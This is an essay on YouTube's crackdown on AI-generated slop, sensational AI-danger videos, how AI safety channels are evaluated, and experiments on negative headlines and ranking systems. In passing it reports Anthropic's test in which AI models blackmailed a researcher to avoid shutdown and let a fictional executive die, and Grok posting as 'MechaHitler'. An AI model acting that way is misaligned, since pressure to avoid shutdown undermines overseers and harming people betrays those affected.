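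In September 2026, YouTube terminated 20 channels a day after Semafor published Tani's report on actors who read AI-written political scripts. *YouTube cracks down on 'ghost creators'* (Tani and Massara, 2026) quotes the company's statement that these were all 13 channels in the article and seven related ones, and that they had broken its spam rules. YouTube was much slower to act on the fake Loeb channel, which was still online when Tangermann wrote about it, even though Loeb and his fans had filed dozens of reports.

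In August 2026 a claim circulated that YouTube had terminated 130,000 AI slop channels after a Google model found 50,000 clusters of channels that behaved alike. *Youtube Deletes 130,000 User Channels of Useless AI Slop* (Mark, 2026), a short blog post introducing a YouTube video, makes the claim without offering evidence. Neither YouTube nor a major news outlet appears to have confirmed it.

Qué!'s *YouTube ejecuta su purga algorítmica* (2026) made a still larger claim in November, that "millions" of automated channels had lost their advertising income. Only channels that YouTube has reviewed and admitted to its Partner Program earn this income, so the number needs far better evidence than a headline. The Spanish site adds that ads still run on the videos, which would mean that YouTube still earns money from slop whose creators it refuses to pay.

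In its latest rule change, announced in December 2026, YouTube said that tracks made entirely with AI would no longer receive a share of subscription money (Hutchinson, *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music*, 2026). The rule applies however original the track is, unlike the rule on repetitive videos, which depends on how much the videos resemble each other. Hutchinson expects arguments about how much AI a musician can use before a track counts as fully generated. YouTube is also extending its likeness detection, a tool for finding AI copies of real people, to cover copies of creators' content.

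### Three sample videos about AI danger

Three invented videos show how these rules would apply to AI danger.

The first video is "AI Robot REFUSES Shutdown, Scientists Panic", from a channel that posts three times a day. A synthetic voice reads a rewritten news story over stock footage of robots, and the channel's other videos look and sound the same. YouTube wrote its rule for channels like this, and a reviewer who looked at this one would probably stop it from earning money. The videos would stay up, though, and could keep frightening people without good reason.

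The farm could also adapt by having a language model write about a different experiment each day, with a different opening and structure, since YouTube allows similar videos if each one discusses its own subject specifically. The channel might then pass even if half the experiments were invented, because the rule covers repetition, not accuracy.

In the second video, a cloned Geoffrey Hinton says that AI will kill everyone by 2028. YouTube's impersonation policy forbids such impersonation and allows the company to terminate the channel. Hinton could also file a privacy complaint. The person being imitated normally has to file it themselves. PhoneArena's *YouTube will let you flag AI-generated content for removal* explains that others can do so only if that person is a minor, is dead or has no access to a computer. YouTube then considers whether the video is parody, whether it shows a public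 figure and whether the uploader disclosed the use of AI. YouTube says it tells the uploader about the complaint and gives them a chance to edit or remove the video.

These rules protect Hinton better than they protect viewers. If the makers replaced him with an invented expert, such as "Dr. Adrian Cole, AI safety pioneer", no real person would be impersonated or have grounds to complain. The rule on AI personas might still apply, but AI danger isn't among the subjects YouTube lists. A reviewer could classify the video as political if Dr. Cole told people how to vote on AI regulation. It is hard to say whether only predicting the end of the world would count as advice.

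AI labels offer some protection in such cases, but creators often leave them off. Indicator found that several legal channels showed no AI label, used one inconsistently, or wrongly marked their videos as "auto-dubbed". Stanusch and colleagues found labels on only about half of the AI-generated pictures in their TikTok searches.

The third video is "An AI Tried to Kill Its Boss". Its named host, who isn't an AI persona, wrote the script and appears on camera. The host describes Anthropic's server-room test with correct percentages and links to the study, but never mentions that the boss is fictional. Every video on the channel is different and took a great deal of work. Shock is clearly part of the appeal, but YouTube's second category covers videos that seem designed to shock for the *sole* purpose of getting views, and a host with a list of sources can argue that the video has another purpose.

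YouTube's example of a fake celebrity death comes closer to covering this video. If the host added realistic generated footage of a man collapsing in a server room, and viewers thought it was real, a reviewer might compare the two. Without the footage, a misleading title and a missing sentence wouldn't obviously break any of these rules. Yet this video could easily mislead more people than the other two, because its viewers have good reasons to trust it.

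### Human creators who never show their faces

Some creators who make faceless videos without AI complain that YouTube's campaign against slop is hurting them too. Constantin reports that the recommendation system now favors hosts who appear on camera, which reduces these creators' views.

YouTube's written rules favor creators who show their faces, though they don't require it. Under a separate policy on reused content, creators can earn money from other people's footage if they appear in the video or explain what they have added. YouTube can also withhold payment when its reviewers can't clearly tell that the creator made the content. A historian who narrates archive film off camera has to prove authorship in some other way, while a content farm can hire an actor to appear on screen, as the operators of the political channels did.

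Nobody outside YouTube knows how many human creators the company has penalized by mistake, but there could be many, because most channels are not content farms and even a small error rate would affect a lot of them. In Kapwing's sample of 15,000 channels, 278 used only AI. A detector that caught 95% of those and wrongly flagged 2% of the others would flag about 264 channels correctly and 294 by mistake, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. These error rates are invented, and YouTube's real system may do better, especially where people review its decisions.

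YouTube is also testing a survey that asks viewers to rate videos for AI slop on a five-point scale. Creators doubt that viewers can judge this accurately, and some suspect that Google will use the answers to train its own video generators. The doubt about accuracy fits Li and Banks's finding that Reddit users mostly recognized slop by visible flaws. A human narrator with a flat voice and a small budget for pictures could score worse than a well-funded farm.

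## What channel statistics say about which AI videos get watched

Content farms upload hundreds of videos because their operators can't predict which ones will succeed. Drew Spartz's video about Anthropic's blackmail experiment flopped at first, then reached ten million views. He credits changing "blackmail" to "murder" in the title, based on a detail buried in the research paper, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. Stories like this encourage the belief that sensational videos about AI do better than careful ones.

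### "Blackmail" becomes "murder"

Spartz uploaded the video on October 1, 2025, according to Social Discovery. *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (Abramovitch and Chen, 2025), a comparison of AI safety channels, had come out in September. On October 8, Abramovitch added a comment that Spartz's new video was doing better than AI in Context's hit about *AI 2027*. If the upload date is right, the video recovered from its poor start within a week.

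A video can recover from a start like that without any change. The recommendation system may need time to find the people who will like a new video, so AI in Context sometimes stops testing and leaves a video alone, according to *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails*.

Creators also usually retitle a video after a bad start, and videos with an unusually bad start tend to do somewhat better afterwards anyway. Suppose twenty creators each retitle a video that did badly, and two of the videos then take off for unrelated reasons. Those two creators can tell a persuasive story about retitling, while the other eighteen probably won't mention their results.

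Spartz seems to have changed more than one word of the title. If the old title was the one preserved in *Sources for No, Seriously, an AI Blackmailed a Researcher To Avoid Shutdown*, he also changed the opening words to "It Begins", added "literally" and removed the mention of the researcher. He may have changed the thumbnail too. Even if the new title accounted for the whole difference in views, we couldn't tell which change in wording was responsible.

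The new title is also about a different story. Journalists had been writing about the blackmail since May, but the server-room test was probably less familiar. People may have clicked because murder is worse than blackmail, or because they hadn't heard about the test. A more accurate title, such as "AI Models Let a Fictional Executive Die in a Test", would have been just as new to them.

To isolate the title's effect, Spartz would have had to show both versions to randomly chosen viewers over the same days, as YouTube's testing tool does and as researchers have done with news headlines. The tool may not find a winner for a video that flops, because the video may get too few impressions (occasions when YouTube shows someone its title and thumbnail), according to Google's *A/B test titles & thumbnails*. If 500 people see each of two titles, and 20 click on the plain one and 30 on the loud one,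 the loud title looks 50% better. But if the titles were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about one test in seven.

Experienced teams find it hard to guess what will work. AI in Context makes dozens of thumbnails for each video, and it made about two-thirds of the winning thumbnails after launch, when it could see how earlier ones were doing. It once tested thumbnails with paid ads before a launch, but the results didn't match how the thumbnails did later. It usually changes titles and thumbnails at different times to tell their effects apart.

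The word "murder" probably helped Spartz, since a rise from a flop to ten million views is very large and a title is the first thing people see. But an alarming title doesn't guarantee that many views. His next video, "POV: What You Would See During an AI Takeover", had about two million after its first few weeks.

### Two hits from AI in Context

AI in Context reached nearly as many people without an exaggerated title. *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (Messinger, 2025) gives the channel's figures up to December 2025. One of the two videos, about superintelligence, retells *AI 2027*. The other covers an incident in which Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted like a Nazi troll.

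| | "We're Not Ready for Superintelligence" | "If you remember one AI disaster, make it this one" |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share watched | 29% | 35% |
| New subscribers | 197,000 | 50,000 |
| Cost, including staff time | About $160,000 | About $174,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |

Floyd had earlier told Abramovitch and Chen that the superintelligence video cost a total of $126,000. Both totals include about $50,000 of direct spending, so the difference comes from how staff time was valued.

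Both titles are alarming, but neither presents a fictional event as real. According to a comment on *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, the makers had expected the superintelligence video to get 15,000 to 50,000 views, and it passed 178,000 by its third day. The channel was new and had almost no subscribers, but 80,000 Hours announced the video in a newsletter that goes to 500,000 people.

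Messinger thinks the subject was probably a major reason for the success. *AI 2027* has drawn viewers for other channels too. The BBC's video about it did unusually well for the BBC, and the YouTuber Mithuna got 8.1 times her usual audience with hers. Messinger also credits the cinematic look, a strong opening, Floyd's charm and earnestness as a presenter, an emotional ending, and repeated testing of titles and thumbnails, which she calls crucial. She doubts that "grabby words" such as "dark reign" necessarily improve a title. Like Spartz's, these are informed guesses from people explaining their own success.

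Viewers watched a larger share of the Grok video than of the superintelligence video, and people who saw its title and thumbnail were more likely to click. Both are usual signs of quality, but the Grok video got less than a third as many views. Since most views come from people who click after YouTube shows them a video, YouTube must have shown the superintelligence video more than three times as often. We therefore can't predict how popular a video will be from its click-through rate unless we also know how many people will be shown it.

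The share watched is also misleading, because it depends on a video's length. Dividing the hours by the views gives a little over nine minutes per view for both videos, so the Grok video's higher percentage is mostly due to its shorter length.

Messinger suggests several reasons for the gap in views. People shared the superintelligence video more in group chats and on social media, and 4% of its traffic came from outside YouTube, compared with 1.1% for the Grok video. The Grok story also trailed off in its second half, and the channel was no longer new. Hank Green, a science presenter with a very large following, told his audience to watch the Grok video twice so that YouTube would show it to everyone, but Messinger couldn't see any effect on its views.

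Viewers accused both videos of fear-mongering. Some thought the Grok video was too soft on Musk, while others thought it was too hard on him. These complaints came from a small and probably unusual group, since the superintelligence video got only about one comment per 250 views, and 97.3% of the people who rated it clicked "like". Still, some viewers find even a fairly careful video alarmist, so complaints are a poor way to tell which videos exaggerate.

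The superintelligence video shows that a video about AI can reach millions of people without an exaggerated title. Fear may still have helped it find an audience, since one of its two endings is the extinction of humanity. The video also isn't careful throughout, because Floyd left out the mistakes in Kokotajlo's earlier forecast.

### Counting viewer-minutes

Views treat someone who leaves after a minute the same as someone who stays for half an hour. Abramovitch and Chen therefore count *viewer-minutes*, where one viewer-minute is one minute of video watched by one person. They then multiply by three weights for quality:

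**Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × message**

- The audience weight is 1 for a person chosen at random from the world's population. It is higher for people with more influence or money, or who might go to work on AI safety. Abramovitch gave Robert Miles's viewers 12, Rational Animations' viewers 4, and every channel at least 2.
- The fidelity weight compares a minute of a channel's videos with a minute of an average Miles video. Someone who would trade two minutes of a channel for one minute of Miles should give that channel 0.5.
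- The message weight runs from 1, for exactly the message the evaluator wants to spread, to −1 for its opposite.

Their fidelity weight measures how well a video gets its message across and how important that message is, not how closely it follows its sources. An accurate but dull channel could get a low weight, and so could a gripping one that gets things wrong. They gave both Species and AI in Context a weight of 0.5. That was before Spartz's "murder" video, but the measure wouldn't necessarily have penalized the video's false claim that the researchers gave no hints.

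Abramovitch and Chen divided the result by each channel's cost and found that good channels produced about 150 to 300 weighted minutes per dollar. A dollar would buy about ten unweighted minutes if spent paying people the world's average wage to watch, or about eight if spent on YouTube ads. Species did well partly because Abramovitch and Chen subtracted its advertising and sponsorship income from its costs. Rational Animations had the most views of any channel they compared but came eighth because it had spent so much. The ranking is meant to help donors, and a high place doesn't mean a channel is popular.

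Chen works for Manifund, a funding platform, and Abramovitch helps decide where its money goes. In his introduction to the newsletter version of the article, Chen writes that videos on AI safety have been among the most popular projects at Manifund, and that it may fund more of them. He and Abramovitch therefore have a good reason to find out which videos work, but also some interest in concluding that videos are worth funding.

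### Disputes over the data and the weights

Creators quickly found errors in the data. Michaël Trazzi, who posts interview clips on TikTok, told Abramovitch and Chen that they had undercounted his watch time by a factor of about ten. Using his own figures for watch time and costs raised his score from 18 to 389 weighted minutes per dollar. Abramovitch kept the higher estimate of Trazzi's costs because it included weeks Trazzi had worked without pay.

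Trazzi also noticed that the 17 million views listed for the Future of Life Institute's podcast were for the institute's whole YouTube channel, and that the podcast itself had about one million. For channels that didn't send data, Abramovitch and Chen assumed that people watched a third of each video on average. Viewers of Trazzi's most popular podcasts watched an average of 12%.

Miles's correction had the greatest effect. Abramovitch and Chen had estimated 31.6 million viewer-minutes for his channel and a cost of $1 million over ten years. Miles reported 46.4 million minutes from his channel's own records, and estimated that people had watched another 97.3 million minutes of the videos he presents on Computerphile, a larger channel about computer science. He also put his total funding at about $300,000. He calculated that Abramovitch and Chen had underestimated his cost-effectiveness by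 a factor of at least twelve. Chen replied that the $1 million was meant to include the value of Miles's unpaid time.

People disagreed even more about the weights. Miles's high audience weight comes partly from the informal survey in which people named him first. Abramovitch had met most of the 50 or so respondents at a workspace and a social event in San Francisco, and he accepts that this biased the sample. Trazzi thinks Miles comes to mind first because he started earliest and shows his face. Still, three people told Abramovitch that they work in AI safety because of Miles's videos, an effect that view counts don't measure.

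Trazzi's YouTube channel got a combined weight of 0.2, one sixtieth of Miles's, though its second most watched video is an interview with Miles. Trazzi's own estimate of the weight was 2.7. A newsletter reader suggested measuring fidelity against Anthropic's videos instead of Miles's, because Miles is at the top of the field. That would change every channel's score but not their order, as long as the evaluator compared them consistently.

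A more basic objection is that a minute may not be the right unit. Jeff Kaufman, a commenter, would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than four million watch an hour-long one. The hour-long video would rank higher by viewer-minutes, with up to 240 million against 200 million. Michael Dickens likewise suspects that the first minute matters far more to a viewer than the hundredth. When he ranked the channels by views per dollar, Trazzi's TikTok clips came first, followed by AI in Context and Species.

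Abramovitch replied that people rarely take action because of a video that lasts a minute or less. He thinks the value of extra minutes falls only slightly, and that five or six million people watching for an hour would be better than 100 million watching for two minutes. In the same discussion, the founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which informs the public about such dangers, reported surveys in which an average of 22% of people lastingly changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk after seeing media coverage of it. The group had also used this method on some YouTube videos. Trazzi pointed to a Siliconversations video that urged viewers to email their representatives and led to about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views. Neither result shows how much an extra minute of watching is worth. AI in Context, which would benefit from a high estimate, says an hour of watching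 its videos could be worth between a three-hundredth and a third as much as an hour spent reading 80,000 Hours' website.

*Stop chasing views*, by the founder of the AI safety course provider Lens Academy, advises creators to count viewers' actions instead of views. It argues that introductory videos will always draw more views than advanced ones because they serve a different purpose. So if a careful technical explanation gets fewer views than a frightening introduction, the reason may be that it is more advanced rather than that it is careful.

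### One hit compared with a whole channel

The last timestamp in the source list for Spartz's "murder" video is 13:24, so the video is about 14 minutes long. Spartz told Abramovitch that people typically watch 30% to 35% of his videos. At 33%, ten million views come to about 46 million viewer-minutes.

| | Viewer-minutes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Spartz's "murder" video | 46 million | Estimate |
| Miles's whole channel, Abramovitch and Chen's figure | 31.6 million | Estimate |
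| Miles's whole channel, his own figure | 46.4 million | Channel records |
| Miles's videos on Computerphile | 97.3 million | Estimate |
| AI in Context's superintelligence video | 84 million | Channel records |
| AI in Context's Grok video | 25 million | Channel records |

In Abramovitch and Chen's original figures, one sensational video by Spartz scored almost 50% higher than Miles's entire channel. That lead depends on the fidelity weight. Miles's weight is 1 by definition, so he comes out ahead if Spartz's is below about 0.68 (31.6 ÷ 46.2), meaning that a minute of the "murder" video is worth less than about 41 seconds of an average Miles video. With the 0.5 that Abramovitch and Chen gave Species, Spartz's total drops to 23 million, below Miles's 31.6 million.

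The audience weight makes a much larger difference. Miles's weight of 12 raises his total to 379 million. Abramovitch and Chen don't give a figure for Spartz in their discussion, but with the minimum audience weight of 2 and a fidelity weight of 0.5, his total is back at 46 million, about an eighth of Miles's. At that audience weight, Spartz would need a fidelity weight more than four times Miles's to match him. If their audiences were equally valuable, the threshold would return to 0.68.

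The same viewing figures can put Spartz almost 50% ahead or Miles eight times ahead, depending on weights that two people chose largely by judgment. Someone who thinks it matters most to reach ordinary voters could reasonably reject the high weight for Miles's technical audience, while someone who wants more researchers in the field might think it too low.

Better data also changes the result. According to the records Miles supplied, his channel and Spartz's video have almost the same number of viewer-minutes before any weighting. If we add Computerphile, Miles has about three times as many as Spartz. But Miles took about ten years to reach that total, while Spartz reached his within months from a single video.

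AI in Context's superintelligence video had fewer views than Spartz's but nearly twice as many viewer-minutes, because it is much longer. It has the most viewer-minutes of any individual video in the table, and it is one of the more careful ones. But it probably cost much more than Spartz's, since he had spent only about $200,000 on all his earlier videos combined.

### Flops, private data and unequal budgets

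All of these comparisons start with channels and videos that people have heard of. Suppose creators make 1,000 sensational videos about AI and 100 careful ones, and each has a 1% chance of reaching a million views. On average, ten sensational videos and one careful video would reach that mark. Someone who looked only at those hits would think exaggeration worked, even though it made no difference to a video's chances. A fair comparison has to include the 990 sensational videos and 99 careful ones that didn't reach a million views.

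A few famous careful videos could also lead people to overlook the effect of exaggeration, even if it doubled a video's chances of success. Two hits from AI in Context show that careful videos can succeed, but not how often they do.

Outsiders can see a video's views but not its click-through rate, its impressions or the titles its creator tried and dropped. Creators choose which of these to publish, and they have more reason to do so after a success. Spartz hasn't said how many views the "murder" video had when he changed its title, so it's unclear how badly it had flopped.

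The videos also differ in many ways besides how sensational they are. Spartz was covering a dramatic experiment, while Miles often explains technical ideas that would be hard to dramatize. AI in Context had a film crew, a rented studio and a mailing list. Miles got about twice as much viewing on Computerphile as on his own channel, which suggests that a channel's size can matter a great deal. The gap was even larger for ControlAI. The videos on its own channel got just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with another creator got 1.6 million.

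For a fairer test, researchers could take a random sample of AI videos, including ones few people watched, and have people who didn't know the view counts rate how far each video exaggerated its sources. The researchers could then compare videos by the same creator on similar subjects. YouTube has the data that isn't public, including every impression and discarded title, but it doesn't appear to have published such a comparison.

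## What experiments on headlines and ranking systems show

A randomized experiment shows different versions of the same thing to similar groups of people, so it can separate the effect of an alarming title from that of the subject, the budget or luck, which view counts alone can't do. Nobody appears to have published one on videos about AI danger, so the evidence comes from news headlines, Twitter posts and YouTube videos on other subjects.

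### One more negative word

The largest public collection of headline experiments probably comes from Upworthy, a website launched in 2012 that became famous for clickbait. Its editors commonly had to write 25 headlines for a story. The site then tested the most promising ones by showing each visitor one of them at random. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 12,448 of these tests, in which 53,699 headlines got 2.8 million clicks. The researchers committed to their hypotheses and methods before they saw the data.

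Researchers compared Upworthy headlines for the same story, using a standard dictionary to count negative words such as "wrong", "bad" and "awful". In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%. Each positive word lowered it by 1.0%, even though Upworthy promoted itself as a source of positive news.

The 2.3% increase for each negative word is relative to the existing clicks, not to the number of people who see the headline. If 100,000 people see a headline, 1,390 click at Upworthy's average click-through rate of 1.39%. One more negative word raises that to 1,422. If every further word had the same effect, doubling the clicks would take about 30 negative words, twice as many words as the headline has. A gain of 32 clicks is useful to a site that publishes thousands of stories, but it can't make an unpopular story popular.

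Wording can matter more than this average suggests. In one test of headlines about a girl's answers to questions on cartoons, a headline ending "It Still Crushed Me" had a click-through rate of 1.10%, while one with the words "Incredibly Troubling" had 0.66%, although each had exactly one negative word. Some of the gap is probably luck, since the average headline in these tests got only about 52 clicks. Still, this test is a closer parallel to Spartz's change from "blackmail" to "murder", which swapped one negative word for another. We can learn very little about such a swap from the average effect of adding a negative word.

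Upworthy also randomized whole headlines rather than single words. Robertson and colleagues adjusted for length and complexity, but an editor who wrote a more negative headline may also have made it more specific or mysterious, and the 2.3% would include some of the effect of those changes.

The archive also has a known fault. Matias (2024), who helped publish it, explains that between June 2013 and January 2014 a server cache probably showed everyone the same headline for a while, then switched everyone to the next, so the groups in those tests may not have been random. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without the suspect tests, which make up 22% of the archive, and got nearly identical results.

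Other researchers have found much the same pattern in Upworthy's data. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* reports that headlines with negative emotion words got more clicks. Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, conclude that negative language and language about social groups each add clicks. All three teams got similar results, so the finding doesn't depend on one method, but they used the same archive, so it may not hold on other sites.

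### Fear words lowered the click-through rate

Videos about AI doom depend on fear more than on negativity in general. Robertson and colleagues had predicted that words linked to fear, anger and sadness would all attract clicks in the Upworthy experiments, but only words linked to sadness did. The table shows the effect of raising a headline's share of each type of word by one standard deviation, a measure of how much headlines typically differ. The last column shows what these effects would mean for 100,000 people at the average click-through rate.

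| Type of word | Change in the odds of a click | Change in clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | +1.5% | +21 |
| Positive | −0.8% | −11 |
| Sadness | +0.7% | +10 |
| Fear | −0.7% | −10 |
| Joy | −0.9% | −12 |
| Anger | No clear effect | – |

The result for anger was inconclusive, so a small effect in either direction remains possible.

Robertson and colleagues suggest that fear and anger may affect what people share more than what they click, because sharing is public and clicking is private. People shared AI in Context's superintelligence video in group chats, which may have helped it, but only 4% of its traffic came from outside YouTube. Sharing would therefore explain most of the video's success only if early outside visitors led YouTube to recommend it much more widely.

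Searching for words on a list also misses some frightening headlines. Spartz's title "Something Strange Is Happening." is ominous without naming anything to be afraid of. And Upworthy's readers had come for uplifting stories, so they might have avoided frightening ones that a subscriber to an AI-danger channel would seek out. For these reasons, the Upworthy tests don't show that frightening titles fail to attract clicks on YouTube, though they are evidence against the common assumption that more frightening words always bring more clicks.

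### Engagement and what people say they want

On social media, a ranking system largely decides who sees a headline. Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied Twitter's system in February 2023 and reported the results in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). The system ranked posts by predicting whether a user would engage with them, for example by replying, sharing or lingering. The researchers recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of posts for each person: the ten that Twitter's system would have shown first and, for comparison, the ten newest from accounts the person followed. The participants then rated all the posts in random order, without knowing which set a post came from.

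The posts that Twitter's ranking system chose expressed more anger than the newest posts, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more anxiety, by 0.23. Anxiety was the measured emotion closest to fear. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average chosen post would express more anger than about 68% of the newest posts and more anxiety than about 59%.

Milli and colleagues also asked participants whether they wanted to see more posts like those they were shown. Participants wanted the system's choices slightly more than the newest posts overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but wanted its political posts less than the newest political posts, by 0.18. When the researchers reranked each person's posts by these answers, anger, sadness and anxiety all fell. The selected posts were also less partisan and hostile, almost entirely because they included fewer posts from the other political side and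 less hostility toward the reader's own. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. People's stated preferences therefore don't measure whether posts are fair or accurate.

The study is good evidence that ranking by engagement can favor emotional posts beyond what users choose by following people. It covers only the top ten posts at one moment, and the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Nobody checked whether the emotional posts were exaggerated. The study also can't show how many extra views a post gets from being angry or anxious, because it measured which posts reached the top of a feed, not how many people saw each one.

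### Automated viewers on YouTube

Researchers outside YouTube can't change its recommendations for real users, so many use *sock puppets*, automated accounts that imitate viewers. In *YouTube Recommendations Reinforce Negative Emotions*, Habib and Nithyanand (2025) used 560 of these accounts. Each started from one video on news, fitness, gaming or a random subject, then picked 100 videos in a row from the Up Next list. Some accounts always picked the video whose transcript scored highest for angry words. Others did the same for grievance, group identity, or negative or positive language, and control accounts picked at random.

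Accounts that started from news and looked for anger got recommendations with angry-word scores 138% higher than the control accounts did. For those that started from fitness, the difference was 271%. Increases were only 4% to 49% for accounts that looked for positive language. As a check, some accounts looked for videos with a high proportion of the letter "h", which means nothing to viewers, and their scores rose by 20% to 32%.

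Habib and Nithyanand conclude that YouTube amplifies negative emotions, but much of their evidence also fits a simpler explanation, that YouTube recommends videos on similar subjects. An account that always picks the angriest video will see recommendations related to angry videos, even if the system doesn't measure anger. When the researchers requested recommendations for the same videos without signing in, the anger scores were usually a little higher, so the video on screen seems to have mattered more than the account's history. The study didn't test fear, and the paper is an unfinished draft with "XX" and "YY" in place of some numbers.

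Real people don't choose videos the way automated accounts do. The University of Pennsylvania's *The YouTube Algorithm Isn’t Radicalizing People* describes a study that matched automated accounts with real users. On average, the accounts that followed YouTube's recommendations watched less partisan material than the real people did, and the difference was larger for people who watched a lot of it. This suggests that viewers' own tastes, rather than the recommendations, led them to those videos. Some of the audience for AI doom videos may likewise want them, though people's taste for stories about extinction might be weaker than their taste for partisan politics.

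Another experiment randomly assigned about 9,000 people to politically slanted or balanced recommendations in a setting that resembled YouTube. The University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube* reports that the recommendations had limited effects on polarization. Unlike an audit with automated accounts, the experiment tested human viewers, but it varied the political slant of the recommendations, not how sensational they were.

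Newer audits have also concentrated on politics. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) used automated viewers to record which news sources and political leanings YouTube recommended during France's 2022 presidential campaign. Such work is getting harder because YouTube's official data service no longer supports the kind of study that was once common (*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, 2025).

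Older results may also be out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) describes an attempt to repeat earlier audits of the platform, which took about nine months and found that the situation had changed significantly in three years. There is no reason to expect YouTube to be more stable.

### Misleading thumbnails

Naveed, Pervez and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Clicks from Baits*, collected 2,843 YouTube videos in eight countries. They judged 1,359 of the thumbnails misleading. Those videos had 7.6 billion views in total, an average of about 5.6 million each. Only 65 of the videos were taken down over seven weeks.

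This shows that a video with a misleading thumbnail can become very popular, but not that the thumbnail made it popular, because the researchers looked for videos partly through trending searches, which tend to lead to popular videos of every kind. They also quote a figure from earlier work, that misleading thumbnails get 14% more clicks than accurate ones, but don't explain how it was measured.

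Naveed and colleagues tested whether AI models could catch misleading thumbnails, and the best one was right 93.8% of the time. It did worst on science and technology, at 87.5%. The models compared each thumbnail with its video but didn't check the video against its sources, so a thumbnail about an attempted murder would pass if the narrator repeated the claim, whether or not it was true.

For another collection, *YTClickbait21K*, Islam, Jubaer and colleagues (2026) had three people judge each of 21,238 videos from 40 channels. At least two of the three called the video clickbait in 45% of cases. News and documentary channels such as the BBC and DW had less clickbait than entertainment channels such as MrBeast. Using these labels to test whether clickbait gets more views would be partly circular, because the people labeling the videos could see the view counts and were told to take engagement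 into account.

Platforms can run controlled experiments on thumbnails and titles, and the gains they report are small. *Billion-Scale Thumbnail Optimization for Uncurated Short-Form Videos via Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) describes a system that tries several thumbnails for a short video and gradually shows the most successful one more often. The system raised a measure of satisfied clicks by 1.72%. *The Value of AI-Generated Metadata for UGC Platforms* (2024) reports a large field experiment on another video platform, where AI-written titles raised the number of watches from ordinary recommendations by 1.5% and total watch time by 0.9%. The researchers attribute the gains to better recommendations, because a clearer title helps the system work out who might like a video.

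People may choose differently in a side-by-side test than in a real feed. In *What Would You Click?* (2026), people picked a thumbnail tailored to their tastes 63.3% of the time and the original only 7.6% of the time. But several of the options were tailored, and all of them were for the same video, whereas a real feed would also have offered other videos.

None of these three experiments compared honest thumbnails or titles with misleading ones. They suggest how much a platform can gain from better thumbnails and titles, but a creator who uses misleading ones could gain or lose more.

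### A viewer who can leave

Upworthy's tests measured only clicks, so a reader who felt cheated a second later counted the same as one who read to the end. On YouTube, watch time counts too, so creators lose out when viewers leave because a video doesn't deliver what its title promised.

If a negative word gets a title 2.3% more clicks, total watch time stays the same when disappointment makes the average viewer watch about 2.2% less. For a video that people watch for nine minutes on average, as with AI in Context's two hits, that is 12 seconds. Even the doubtful 14% gain from a misleading thumbnail would disappear if viewers left about 66 seconds sooner. A title that promises something the video doesn't contain should therefore usually produce less total watch time than an honest one.

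A video with an exaggerated title can avoid this penalty if it still keeps people watching, as a gripping account of the server-room test may do. If the title also attracts people who like dark stories, they may watch for longer than average.

Surveys have the same weakness, because viewers can mark a video down for misleading them only if they notice. Someone who finishes Spartz's video without learning that Kyle Johnson is fictional may sincerely give it five stars. Surveys should be much better at identifying boring or obviously dishonest videos than enjoyable ones that contain a false claim. YouTube has never published how much weight surveys have in its recommendations, according to OutlierKit's *YouTube Satisfaction Signals*.

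### How much of the gap this explains

A small advantage could grow on YouTube, because the response of early viewers affects how many more people see a video. As an invented example, suppose YouTube shows a video in a series of rounds, and a better title raises the ratio of each round's audience to the previous round's by 2.3%. After 20 rounds the audience would be about 58% larger than with the weaker title, and after about 100 rounds it would be ten times as large. Upworthy's tests can't show whether this happens, because they compared headlines among the people who saw them and didn't measure how far each headline could spread.

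View counts for real videos differ by much more than a few percent. Spartz's "murder" video reached about five times as many views as his next one had after its first few weeks, and AI in Context's superintelligence video got more than three times as many as its Grok video. All four had alarming titles. Negative wording probably helps videos like these a little, and a particular title may help a lot, but the experiments are not good evidence that exaggeration explains most of such a gap.

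These experiments can't show how much of the rest comes from subject, novelty or storytelling. Upworthy's randomized tests compared headlines for the same story, so they can't show the effect of the subject. They also measured clicks, so they can't show whether storytelling kept people reading. There is a hint that novelty matters, because Upworthy's click-through rates fell as the site got older. The odds of a click were about 27% lower for each standard deviation increase in the site's age, compared with a 1.5% gain for the same increase in negative words. Robertson and colleagues suspect that readers got used to the style. The site's age wasn't randomized, and its audience may have changed in other ways, but a creator who copies last year's successful title could have the same problem.

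## Effects on viewers, politics and AI models

Critics say that stories about AI causing human extinction distract people from the harm AI already does, and that these stories drove one young man to attack the home of OpenAI's chief executive. In May 2026, Anthropic blamed frightening text for its own model's blackmail. Researchers have run controlled experiments on distraction and on AI training, but the claim about violence rests on a single criminal case.

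### Whether extinction stories crowd out other worries

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the distraction claim in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. The first group read about AI as a catastrophic threat, the second about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in style.

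People who read about catastrophe rated AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. The average would rise by 0.28 points if 28 of every 100 people raised their rating by one point and the rest kept theirs the same.

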